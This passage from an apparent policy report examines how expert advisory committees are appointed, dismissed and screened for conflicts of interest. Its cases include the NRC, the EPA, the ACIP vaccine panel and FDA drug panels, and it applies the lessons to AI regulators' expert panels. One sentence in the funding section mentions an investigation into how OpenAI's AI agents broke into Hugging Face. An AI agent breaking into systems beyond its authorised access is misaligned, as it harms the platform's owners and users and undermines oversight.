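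Hiring a member can take up to a year from the first proposal to the first day of work. The commissioners have to approve the search, the NRC has to advertise it, and the staff tell professional societies about it to attract more candidates. Bailey asked for an answer by 29 April 2026, and the specialist's term ends in May 2027. If the search took a full year from that date, the new member and the specialist would have almost no overlap.

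The six vacancies on the 15-seat committee come at a bad time because many of the reactors now awaiting review use new fuels and coolants. The executive order of May 2025 cut the committee's work to the statutory minimum, but Bailey reported that work on new reactors was steady and increasing. She listed what the new member should know, from passive safety features and the flow of heat and coolant to advanced alloys and international design codes. With so many seats empty, each new member has to cover a wide range of subjects.

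Nothing in the memo suggests that the commissioners kept seats empty on purpose. Doing so would not have violated the statute, which sets a maximum of 15 members but no minimum. An agency that finds its advisers inconvenient can often wait for their terms to expire, which attracts much less attention than dismissing them.

The EU has a good remedy for long vacancies. Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat go on a reserve list for the length of the panel's term, and the Commission can draw on it when it dismisses a member. Under the version of the call for applicants circulated by an Italian university, members also stay in office until the Commission replaces them. If an AI regulator took a year to replace its only specialist in biological risks, for example, several generations of models might be released and superseded in the meantime. A reserve list, a minimum number of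 members and a deadline for filling vacancies would be easy to include in the founding law.

### The EPA's advisers, 2017 to 2025

The EPA has replaced advisers in several ways without abolishing their committees. In October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from its advisory committees, though scientists working for regulated companies could still serve. He argued that scientists who depended on the agency for money could not advise it independently. Critics replied that the EPA funds much of the academic research on pollution, so the ban excluded many of the people who knew the most about it.

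Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In February a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not explained why it stopped letting grant holders serve. In March the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, let a challenge under the Federal Advisory Committee Act proceed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*. In April the appeals court in Washington held that the agency had failed to address existing government ethics rules, which did not bar grant holders from serving. The EPA then dropped its ban on grant holders.

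Pruitt had put his policy in writing, which helped the challengers. Woodward and Zorn (2026), government lawyers defending a different set of appointments, describe the directive in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* as a single published rule that excluded a whole class of scientists as soon as the EPA issued it. Courts are used to reviewing such rules. Even so, the rulings took more than two years. By then the EPA had filled seats under the ban, and striking down the rule did not remove those appointees.

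The next administration went further. On 31 March 2021 Michael Regan, the new administrator, dismissed every member of the SAB and CASAC. He said the agency needed to undo political interference in their selection, and he invited them to reapply. Two of them, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued, saying the new committees lacked members from industry. A federal judge refused to block the committees' work.

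In early 2025, under President Trump, the EPA again dismissed the members of both committees. Many scientists who objected had seen the 2021 dismissals as a way to correct bad appointments. They may have been right about the quality of those members, but the next administrator has the same power and may disagree about which appointments were bad.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964 on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director may reject its recommendations, but Congress has attached consequences to them, for example by requiring private insurers to cover vaccines that ACIP recommends.

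On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), and two days later he appointed the first replacements. The normal appointment process takes about two years, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to* (2026). It includes outreach to professional organisations, letters of recommendation and a detailed review by a steering committee. Kennedy skipped these steps, and his department did not publish the usual notice seeking candidates.

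The new committee voted to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and to leave the first hepatitis B dose for most newborns to individual decisions. It also voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups, which had been suing the government since July 2025, challenged these changes and the appointments.

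Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in the challengers' favour on 16 March 2026. The ruling was preliminary, so he decided only that they would probably win. He read the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership, which covers a committee's functions as well as points of view, alongside ACIP's charter. The charter calls for members who know about immunisation, have expertise in using or studying vaccines, or can assess vaccines' safety and effectiveness.

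The judge then reviewed the members individually. He found no evidence of relevant vaccine expertise for six, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician, and thought three others had too little. One of the three, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Another was known for early work on the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, but had done it in the 1980s and 1990s. The third was an epidemiologist with 115 publications, none of which the judge could connect to vaccines on the evidence before him.

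That left six members out of 15 with meaningful experience. Two of them had joined after the challengers filed their request, and Murphy assumed they were qualified. He suspended the other 13 appointments, including those of four people he had not found unqualified, because he thought the selection process was tainted. He also suspended the new committee's three votes and the January cuts to the childhood schedule.

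The government appealed only the decision on the appointments. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment has no legal effect of its own, because an adviser's recommendation binds nobody until the CDC's director adopts it. They say a court may therefore review the director's later decision, and consider the committee's lack of balance then, but may not vet the members beforehand. They warn that the ruling offers a template for "judicial credentialing" of advisers throughout the government. They also argue that Murphy should have suspended no more appointments than were needed to restore balance.

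The First Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that some judges questioned how Murphy had framed his order. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain the legal basis for blocking the appointees. ACIP had not met since March, had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third later that month. A similar case in California, brought by fourteen states and the governor of Pennsylvania, is waiting for the result of the appeal.

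A win for the paediatricians would not bring back the 17 experts. Woodward, Mimnaugh and Zorn (2026) write in *Defendants-Appellants' Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date* that the appeal concerns who controls the choice of the new committee, not whether to reseat the old one. The government's lawyers say that if the government wins, Kennedy would appoint a different committee and bear the judge's criticisms in mind. The lawsuit may therefore improve the next appointments even if the challengers lose.

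Meanwhile, nobody is giving the advice. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but without a working ACIP the vaccine could not get the recommendation that triggers insurance coverage. Nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations also refer to ACIP's recommendations. The challengers told the court that people would still be able to get flu vaccines that autumn. But a legal remedy does clear harm when it protects a committee's quality by leaving it without enough members to meet.

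### Two federal AI advisory bodies

The first US standing advisory bodies on AI show what happens to such bodies when they have little legal protection. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders and public officials, so it was more of a stakeholder forum than an expert committee. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, for dividing responsibilities.

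The department created the board under a 2023 executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at the same time, so the board lasted only about nine months.

The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer basis. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Department to establish it to advise the President and the office that coordinates federal AI policy, so an official cannot abolish it. But its first members, appointed in April 2022, had three-year terms that ran out a few months after the change of administration. A committee required by statute can still be left without members.

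### Which protections held

Fixed terms did not protect members of ACIP, the SAB and CASAC from early dismissal. A term mostly sets when a member's job ends if nobody ends it sooner. The ACRS statute sets four-year terms but has no provision on removal, so ACRS members may not be much safer.

Founding a committee by statute protected the committee but not its members. The SAB and CASAC both rest on statutes, so the EPA could not abolish them, but it twice removed all the members of each. A later administration could refill both committees without asking Congress. The Homeland Security board had no statutory protection and ceased to exist.

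The next step is to limit removal to stated grounds, but a recent American case suggests that this may not protect members. The law allows the President to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029, without citing any of these grounds. The protection failed for one of the regulator's own heads, so unpaid or part-time advisers can hardly rely on it.

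The EU panel's rules allow the Commission to dismiss a member who no longer meets the requirements on independence and confidentiality, and they do not list disagreement with the AI Office as a ground for dismissal. However, the circulated version of the call for applicants adds members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to discussions. This is a reasonable way to deal with someone who never attends, but it is vague enough to cover someone who is merely difficult to work with, and the Commission decides whether it applies. A designer who needs such a ground should define it by missed meetings or unfinished work.

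The rule on balance and the published selection process worked better in the vaccine case, at least in the first court. ACIP's charter described the expertise the committee needed, which gave Judge Murphy a standard to apply. The committee also had a normal way of choosing members, so he could ask why the secretary had abandoned it, and the government gave no reason. Nominations from outside bodies help in the same way. The agency can still reject the nominees, but there is then a record of whom it passed over.

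A charter gives such a standard weak protection because the official bound by the charter can rewrite it. Kennedy renewed ACIP's charter on 1 April 2026, two weeks after the ruling. Rick Jaffe, a lawyer who supports the changes, soon asked Murphy to suspend his order because of the renewal. In *Doing what we have to do*, Jaffe (2026) writes that the new charter directs ACIP to carry out vaccine studies that the CDC had neglected for twenty years. Although the appointments were still blocked in October, important requirements ought to be in the statute.

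The most effective protection was for the committee's role rather than its members. Several statutes tie insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations by name, so Murphy held that the CDC could not change the childhood schedule without consulting it. The government did not appeal that part of the ruling. An official who replaces the members of such a committee must still consult it, and a court has a concrete decision to review.

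This gives an AI committee a reason to want its advice to be a formal step before some decisions, such as classifying a model as a systemic risk. Making advice a formal step would help less with warnings. If the courts accept the government's argument in the ACIP case, challengers will have to wait for a decision that rests on a badly composed committee's advice. If a committee packed with sympathetic members fails to give a warning, there may never be such a decision to challenge.

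### The case for letting an elected government choose its advisers

There is a serious case for letting governments replace advisers, even though this history can look like politicians interfering with experts. Advisers influence rules that everyone has to obey, but voters can remove only the government, which will get the blame if the rules turn out badly. If a new government wins an election after promising to regulate differently, it is not obvious why the previous government's advisers should stay for another four years.

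Stein similarly thinks political control at the top of the NRC is acceptable so long as the staff and the ACRS can do their technical work independently. Presidents have always used appointments to steer the agency, choosing commissioners to tighten rules, loosen them or stop work on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. Congress expected this, so it staggered the commissioners' five-year terms and allowed no more than three commissioners from any one party.

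He also shows that strong job protection has drawbacks. Since 2019 the NRC's commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days. They finished only a fifth of these votes on time, yet no president removed a commissioner for neglect. In 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating NRC staff and the ACRS. Jaczko kept his post for months before the White House eased him out. Advisers who cannot be dismissed may also become complacent, or keep defending a view that their field has abandoned.

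Another problem is who else would choose the members. Murphy may well have been right about ACIP, where the committee's subject was clear and the gaps were large. A judge would find it harder to say who counts as an expert on frontier AI models. Someone with thirty years of experience in machine learning may know little about how current models behave, while a researcher who has studied them closely may have only three years of experience. Leaving the choice to scientific academies or the existing members would avoid political packing, but could give one school of thought control of the committee.

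These arguments support a government's right to choose new advisers, but they are weaker as a defence of dismissing all the old ones in a day. With 15 members on evenly staggered four-year terms, a new government would fill about four seats a year and have appointed a majority after roughly two years. In the meantime, it would have to hear from members it did not pick, who are also the most likely to notice when the new members have missed something.

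A government will sometimes have good reason to remove members early, for example if a scandal has discredited a committee. The law could allow this if the government publishes its reasons for removing each member, chooses successors through the normal process and keeps the old members in place until the new ones are ready. Under such a rule, Kennedy could still have replaced the members of ACIP, the US vaccine committee, but he would have had to publish his reasons for removing each of the 17, and the committee would have kept working until their successors were ready.

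## Setting conflict-of-interest rules

Secure terms can protect advisers from the regulator, but they don't address advisers' ties to the companies it regulates. The doctors who know a new drug best have often run its trials or advised its maker. A regulator loses their knowledge if it excludes them all, but may get advice that favours the company if it accepts them all. Money from the regulator can also raise doubts, the reason the EPA gave in 2017 for barring its grant holders from its advisory committees. The FDA has unusually detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and researchers have compared its advisers' financial ties with how they voted.

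### Financial, intellectual and apparent conflicts

A member has a **financial conflict** when the decision under discussion could make or lose them money. Shares in the company seeking approval create a conflict, and so do shares in a competitor, which could lose sales if the product is approved. US law also treats the financial interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners, employer and any prospective employer as the member's own. A professor can therefore have a conflict because of a contract her university holds.

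An **intellectual conflict** comes from a member's ideas and reputation. Someone who has spent a career defending a theory has a reason to resist evidence against it, even if no company has ever paid them. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a paper on how panels write treatment guidelines, adds that members who cite their own research may help their careers and their chances of future funding. These conflicts are hard to regulate because almost anyone worth appointing has published an opinion. It makes more sense to appoint people who disagree with each other and stop them from judging their own studies than to look for experts without views.

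A member has an **appearance of conflict** when the law does not require them to withdraw, but a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), which was still a draft ten years later, covers cases such as a member who stopped consulting for the company involved eight months ago, or whose mother works there.

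### How the FDA screens a member before a meeting

The FDA screens members again before each meeting, because a tie that is harmless for one drug may be a conflict for the next. FDA (2008) sets out the procedure as a flowchart for staff. Its main steps, with the publication rules the agency updated in 2014, are as follows:

1. **Staff define the matter.** They ask whether the meeting will directly and predictably affect the finances of particular companies. A talk on statistical methods will not, so everyone may attend. An application to sell a drug will.
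2. **The member fills in a form.** Staff list the companies affected, usually the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and the makers of close competitors. They send the list with Form 3410, a confidential financial disclosure report.
3. **Staff apply the criminal statute.** Under 18 USC 208, government employees, including part-time advisers, may not take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The exemptions cover diversified mutual funds and small shareholdings, among other things.
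4. **Staff rule out the most serious conflicts.** The FDA does not give waivers to the lead investigator in a company-funded study of the drug under review, or of a competing drug for the same condition. Members also normally have to withdraw if their family's conflicting interests exceed $50,000, though the commissioner can make an exception.
5. **The FDA decides between recusal and a waiver.** Recusal means that the member takes no part in the matter. A waiver lets the member take part despite the conflict, sometimes without a vote. The FDA has to find that its need for the member outweighs the potential conflict, and staff should usually document a search for someone equally qualified with fewer ties.
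6. **The FDA publishes the waiver.** Under FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014), it posts the type of interest, the company, a dollar range and its reasons at least 15 days before the meeting. If it learns of a conflict late, it must post the waiver by the day of the meeting.

Only one year of a continuing contract counts toward the $50,000 limit, so a $100,000 consulting deal spread over five years counts as $20,000.

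The criminal statute also covers only a member's current interests. If a member's consulting contract ended last month, staff apply the looser rules on appearances. Under these rules, the FDA can authorise the member to take part if its interest in their participation outweighs the likely damage to public confidence. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the agency issues such authorisations at 27 per cent of meetings and has never posted one. The public can therefore read about a member's current shareholding but not about a consulting job that ended just before the meeting.

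The procedure depends on what members report. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the part of Form 3410 about appearances takes up roughly 2 per cent of the form, under the heading "Other Involvements", and is easy to overlook. Even ties on public record can go unmentioned. KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties* found that most of the advisers on one panel had taken money from the device's maker or done research it funded. One was linked to hundreds of payments totalling almost $200,000. The FDA had not disclosed these ties, although they were listed in a public federal database.

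### The waiver cap and the policy on industry employees

Until January 2002, an official at the start of an FDA meeting typically announced that a member had a waiver and gave no details. The FDA then began to require officials to disclose the type of conflict, a dollar range and whether the conflict involved the sponsor or a competitor, but not the competitor's name. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found that disclosure of the required details rose to at least 94 per cent at product meetings, while disclosure of competitors' names fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

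In 2007 Congress went further and told the FDA to reduce the number of waivers per attending member each year, so that by 2012 the rate would be no more than 75 per cent of the 2007 rate. It also allowed waivers only where the committee needed the member's "essential expertise". According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*, the FDA's draft policy would have stopped anyone with a financial conflict from voting, but the final version of 2008 dropped that provision.

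The cap was based on the 2007 rate, but nobody had shown that this rate, or three-quarters of it, was right. The agency also had trouble filling seats, especially on its drug committees. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, said in Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, "The more you get into it, the thornier and more complex it gets." In 2012 Congress removed the cap and the essential-expertise test but kept the duty to publish waivers.

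Conflicts did not return to their old level on at least one committee. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* covers 34 meetings and 476 votes. Members with conflicts, all of whom had waivers, cast about 33 per cent of the votes in 2001–2005, 8 per cent in 2006–2010, 7 per cent in 2011–2015 and 10 per cent in 2016–2020. The fall coincided with the 2007 law, but also with critical press coverage and pressure from Congress, so the cap may not have caused it.

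In April 2025 FDA Commissioner Martin Makary announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve as official committee members where the law allowed the agency to exclude them. They could still attend and present their views, and the FDA said it might make exceptions when nobody else had the necessary expertise. In *Advisory panels need to be reformed* (2025), BioCentury expected the effect to be more symbolic than practical. MedTech Dive pointed out that the industry representatives on these committees already had no vote. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, the economist Genevieve Kanter said that a 1997 law has been read as requiring an industry representative on every newer committee.

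The policy removes people who openly spoke for industry and were exempt from the conflict laws. But the same announcement promised a larger role for patients and caregivers, whose ties are harder to see because patient advocates may not mention their groups' donors. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

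### Do members with conflicts vote differently?

Lurie and colleagues collected the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members' appearances ended in recusal. To analyse votes, they picked one question from each of 76 meetings that had taken a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

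The first analysis compared members within the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as colleagues without one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60 per cent of unconflicted members voted yes, about 66 per cent of conflicted members would do so. For ties to a competitor, the ratio was 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28). For ties to the sponsor, it was 0.74, but this estimate came from only 11 meetings and its interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could be in either direction.

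It is odd that members with money from a competitor favour the drug. The study suggests that any industry ties may simply indicate a friendly attitude to industry. If so, the ties did not cause the votes, and cutting them would not change how the members think.

They also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug in 31 of the 43 meetings with a conflict, but the result never changed. The figure of 31 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many panels voted unanimously for the drug, and removing any three members from a 12 to 0 vote shrinks the margin to nine. The study also found no relationship between the share of conflicted members at a meeting and the outcome of the vote.

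Both sides said the result supported their position. In the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, supporters of the FDA said it proved the agency's policies were working. Peter Lurie replied in FDAnews' *Study Blasts FDA Advisory Committees Regarding Conflicts of Interest* that FDA officials "count votes", so a wider margin makes them more likely to follow the advice. The same article repeated the study's misleading claim that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug. The calculation compared individual members' votes, so it could not show an effect on the meeting's outcome.

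*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It used a statistical model to compare members with different kinds of ties. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) between groups of members. The last column converts them into percentages, assuming that 60 per cent of members without ties vote yes.

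| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Example of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

A member who works for several rival companies has less reason to please any one of them, which would explain the pattern. But 1.49 and 1.16 are close, and the difference between them may not be statistically significant even if only one of the two results is. The advisory-board result is much larger and harder to dismiss.

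Even so, it does not show that the board seat changed anyone's vote, because companies will tend to choose doctors who already think well of their drugs. A stronger study would follow the same members before and after they acquired a tie. Both studies also rely on conflicts that members disclosed, and mostly on those the FDA tolerated, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the agency stopped screening. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of research up to November 2024, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

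The review found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. This is partly because companies bring their supporters. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in. Speakers do not have to disclose such help, although PharmaVoice reports that 43 per cent of 1,481 testimonies over nine years came from people who did disclose a conflict. A committee could easily require disclosure from everyone who addresses it.

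### Payments after the vote

Screening before a meeting cannot detect a reward that comes later. For a 2018 investigation in Science, Charles Piller examined company payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. A federal database covering 2013 to 2016 showed that 40 of the doctors received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

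The totals include research money that went to institutions, so they need careful reading. The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin voted for the anticlotting drug Brilinta in 2010, and its maker, AstraZeneca, later declared nearly $2 million in research payments linked to him. He said the money went to Duke University for a large trial, and that his role was to chair the committee monitoring the trial's data.

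The investigation found that later payments were common, but it does not show that members expected them when they voted, or that they would have received less if they had voted no. Companies pay prominent specialists for trials and lectures whether or not they have served on a committee, and the article does not compare these doctors with similar ones who voted no or never served. Payments from competitors are especially hard to interpret, since a competitor might have preferred the committee to reject the drug.

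A less publicised finding bears more directly on the FDA's own rules. Piller checked the conflict statements that the 17 highest earners made in journal articles around the time they served. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors, and five of those had also received support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had announced none of these ties and issued no waivers. Some of the doctors said they had told the agency. When *Science* asked for two of these doctors' disclosure forms, the FDA said it could not find the forms.

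A regulator could ban members from taking money from affected companies for a year or two after a vote. Some medical organisations already ask this of the people who write their treatment guidelines. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, thought the idea worth discussing but "thorny", because it could drive some experts away. A short ban that covered only consulting and speaking fees from the sponsor would deter fewer experts than one that also covered research grants.

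### When recusal changes the result

Recusal reverses a panel's decision when the conflicted members would have given the winning side more net votes than its margin. Suppose a panel of 12 votes 7 to 5 for approval, and three of the seven have conflicts. Without those three, the panel would have voted 5 to 4 against approval, assuming everyone else voted the same way. If the panel had instead voted 10 to 2 for approval, with the same three in the majority, their recusal would have left a vote of 7 to 2 for approval.

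At an FDA meeting in February 2005 on the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx, ten of the advisers had ties to the drugs' makers. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, those ten voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return.

| | Full vote | Without conflicted members |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a close vote | 7 to 5 for | 4 to 5 against |
| Example of a clear vote | 10 to 2 for | 7 to 2 for |
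| Bextra | 17 to 13 for | 8 to 12 against |
| Vioxx | 17 to 15 for | 8 to 14 against |

Lurie and colleagues found no reversals partly because their study did not include this meeting. The meeting took place after their study period, and the FDA classed it as a general meeting rather than one about a specific product.

A reversal shows that the conflicted members' votes decided the result, but their ties may not have caused those votes. In the close-vote example, four of the nine unconflicted members voted yes. If each conflicted member had the same four-in-nine chance, all three would vote yes about 9 per cent of the time, which is not very unusual. For Vioxx, the same calculation gives a less than one-in-a-thousand chance that at least nine of the ten conflicted members would vote yes. Chance is a poor explanation for the Vioxx vote, but the ten may have thought well of these drugs before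 any company paid them.

Recusal is also a crude correction. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports Kanter's overall estimate that a tie to the sponsor may make a yes vote 10 percentage points more likely. At that rate, three members with ties would together add only 0.3 yes votes on average, while recusing them removes three votes and their knowledge. Replacing them before the meeting is better. In the close example, approval would keep its majority only if all three replacements voted yes, and two yes votes would produce a tie. A regulator that keeps a list of alternates can have them vote instead of leaving the decision to a panel of nine.

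### Strict exclusion or managed disclosure

Some critics want the FDA to exclude nearly everyone with a conflict. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, studied 11 of the agency's committees and recommended that the FDA stop granting waivers except under very restricted conditions. She argued that a few members can sway a whole panel, citing transcripts in which members described pressure to agree with their colleagues. If she is right, counting conflicted votes understates the influence of conflicts. Lurie and colleagues compare committee members to jurors, whom courts dismiss merely for reading about a trial in the newspaper, and add that a drug committee's advice affects far more people.

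Exclusion also seems more feasible than its opponents suggest. On seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied, members had conflicts in 20 per cent of appearances or fewer. The European Medicines Agency bars advisers with current ties to the company under review, and bars or strictly limits those with ties in at least the previous three years. Carl Elliott, a medical ethicist, told *Science* that many more experts would give up company money if the FDA made them choose, because a committee seat carries prestige.

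Defenders of managed disclosure reply that some subjects have very few experts. No cardiologist was present when an FDA panel considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The panel may have avoided bias on the most important question, but it lacked expertise. Halperin said "the key is disclosure, not squeaky cleanness". Kanter warns in Relias Media that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

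Disclosure works only if somebody reads it and can act on it. A waiver posted 15 days before a meeting gives a journalist time to ask questions, but the member will probably still vote. The FDA's record also suggests that the public never learns about many ties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* proposes checking every form against the payments database, which would help. It also proposes letting members confirm that nothing has changed instead of completing a full form before every meeting, a requirement that deters some of them from serving.

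In a survey reported in Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, people who had served on FDA committees overwhelmingly said that experts with conflicts should be able to take part but not vote. The survey drew 414 responses, from a quarter of those asked. This rule would have let a cardiologist take part in the muraglitazar meeting, but it would not meet Zuckerman's objection, since a persuasive speaker can still sway other members' votes. The conflicted expert could instead give evidence, answer questions in public and leave before the members start to deliberate.

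The voting evidence supports sorting conflicts by type as well as by size. The FDA's $50,000 limit applies to the total of a member's interests in the sponsor and its rivals, so a member who earns $20,000 a year on the sponsor's advisory board is still eligible for a waiver. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that this member is more worrying than one with research grants from five competing companies. A sensible rule would bar anyone who has recently worked for the sponsor and none of its rivals from voting, however little they were paid, and publish all other ties, including those that have ended. An AI regulator would also need a way to check what its advisers report. If it has no payments database like the one for US doctors, it could require the companies to declare what they pay committee members.

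## Applying conflict rules when experts depend on AI companies

The FDA can often replace a conflicted cardiologist with one who has never worked for the company concerned. An AI regulator has fewer alternatives, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models), and people who study those models closely often need money, computing power or access from at least one of those companies.

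### Where the ties come from

Researchers move between AI companies, universities and the independent groups that test models. People who leave a company may keep shares in it, which they often cannot sell while it remains private. Someone who resigned in protest and publicly criticises the company may therefore still gain financially when its value rises.

Universities accept grants and free computing from AI companies. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry money has shifted AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. Companies can therefore influence which subjects have many experts, even without changing any researcher's views.

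Independent testers depend on AI companies for access as well as money. They may need an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards, and a company that dislikes their findings can refuse access next time. A limit in dollars or euros will not cover this dependence, because no money changes hands. Some testers also work under contract for the company whose model they examine.

Testers can turn to charitable donors instead, but a donor's wealth may depend on AI too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) examines the funding of Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The next wave of that giving, which Stan estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Semafor's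 *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy, as a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

None of this suggests that Redwood was lenient with OpenAI, and researchers may not know what their donors own. But an organisation that takes no money from AI companies can still have a budget that rises and falls with those companies' share prices.

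Some research programmes also mix public and private money. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that by February 2026 the Alignment Project, a British government research programme, had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was funding 60 projects. A researcher with one of these grants might reasonably call it public money, although some of the programme's funds came from industry.

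### What Article 10 bars

Article 10 of the EU panel's regulation sets a firm rule on jobs and contracts but leaves most other ties to the Commission's judgement. During their term, members may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The last phrase limits the ban to jobs and contracts that could affect a member's independence. Anyone who subscribes to a chatbot has a contract with its provider, so a ban on all contracts would exclude nearly every AI researcher. The AI Act also counts a university as a provider if it develops an AI tool and puts it into service under its own name, so a ban on all employment by providers would exclude many professors. An Italian university circulated a version of the European Commission's call for applicants that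 omits the phrase, but the regulation is the binding text. The Commission therefore has to decide which jobs and contracts could affect a member's independence.

The ban covers the member's own contracts. If an AI company signs a testing contract with a non-profit, or a grant agreement with a university, the researcher who does the work might not be a party to it. US law would treat the employer's financial interest as the adviser's own. Article 10 has no equivalent rule, though the Commission can still consider the contract when it assigns tasks.

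The ban also does not cover the period before the term. The circulated call requires candidates to be independent when they apply, and applications closed on 14 September 2025. Anyone who left an AI company to apply had therefore been away for at least eight months when the Commission announced the panel. That gap resulted from slow recruitment, and a faster round would shorten it.

The regulation relies on disclosure for ties outside the ban. Members must declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that others could reasonably think compromises it, including relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child. They must update the declaration when circumstances change. The form attached to the circulated call mostly covers the past five years.

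| Tie | Does Article 10 bar it? | Does the form cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at an AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| Job there that ended in the past five years | No | Yes |
| Member's own consulting or testing contract | If it could affect independence | Yes |
| Testing contract held by the member's employer | Not expressly | Not clearly |
| Grant or free computing for the member's research organisation | Not expressly | Yes |
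| Shares in an AI company | Not expressly | Above €10,000, or with at least 5% of votes |
| Grant from a donor who owns AI shares | No | Probably the grant, but not the donor's shares |

The form usefully goes beyond the FDA's by covering "non-monetary support", which should include donated computing and probably special access to models. But it has no column for amounts, so a single paid lecture could look much like a lucrative consulting deal. The threshold for shares applies to each company separately. A member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would have nothing to enter under financial interests despite holding €45,000 in total, although a general question at the end might prompt them to mention it.

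The AI Act requires the AI Office to actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Under the call's guidance, a declared interest does not automatically count as a conflict. If officials decide it does, they can refuse to appoint the person, or appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Officials also check candidates' publications for ties.

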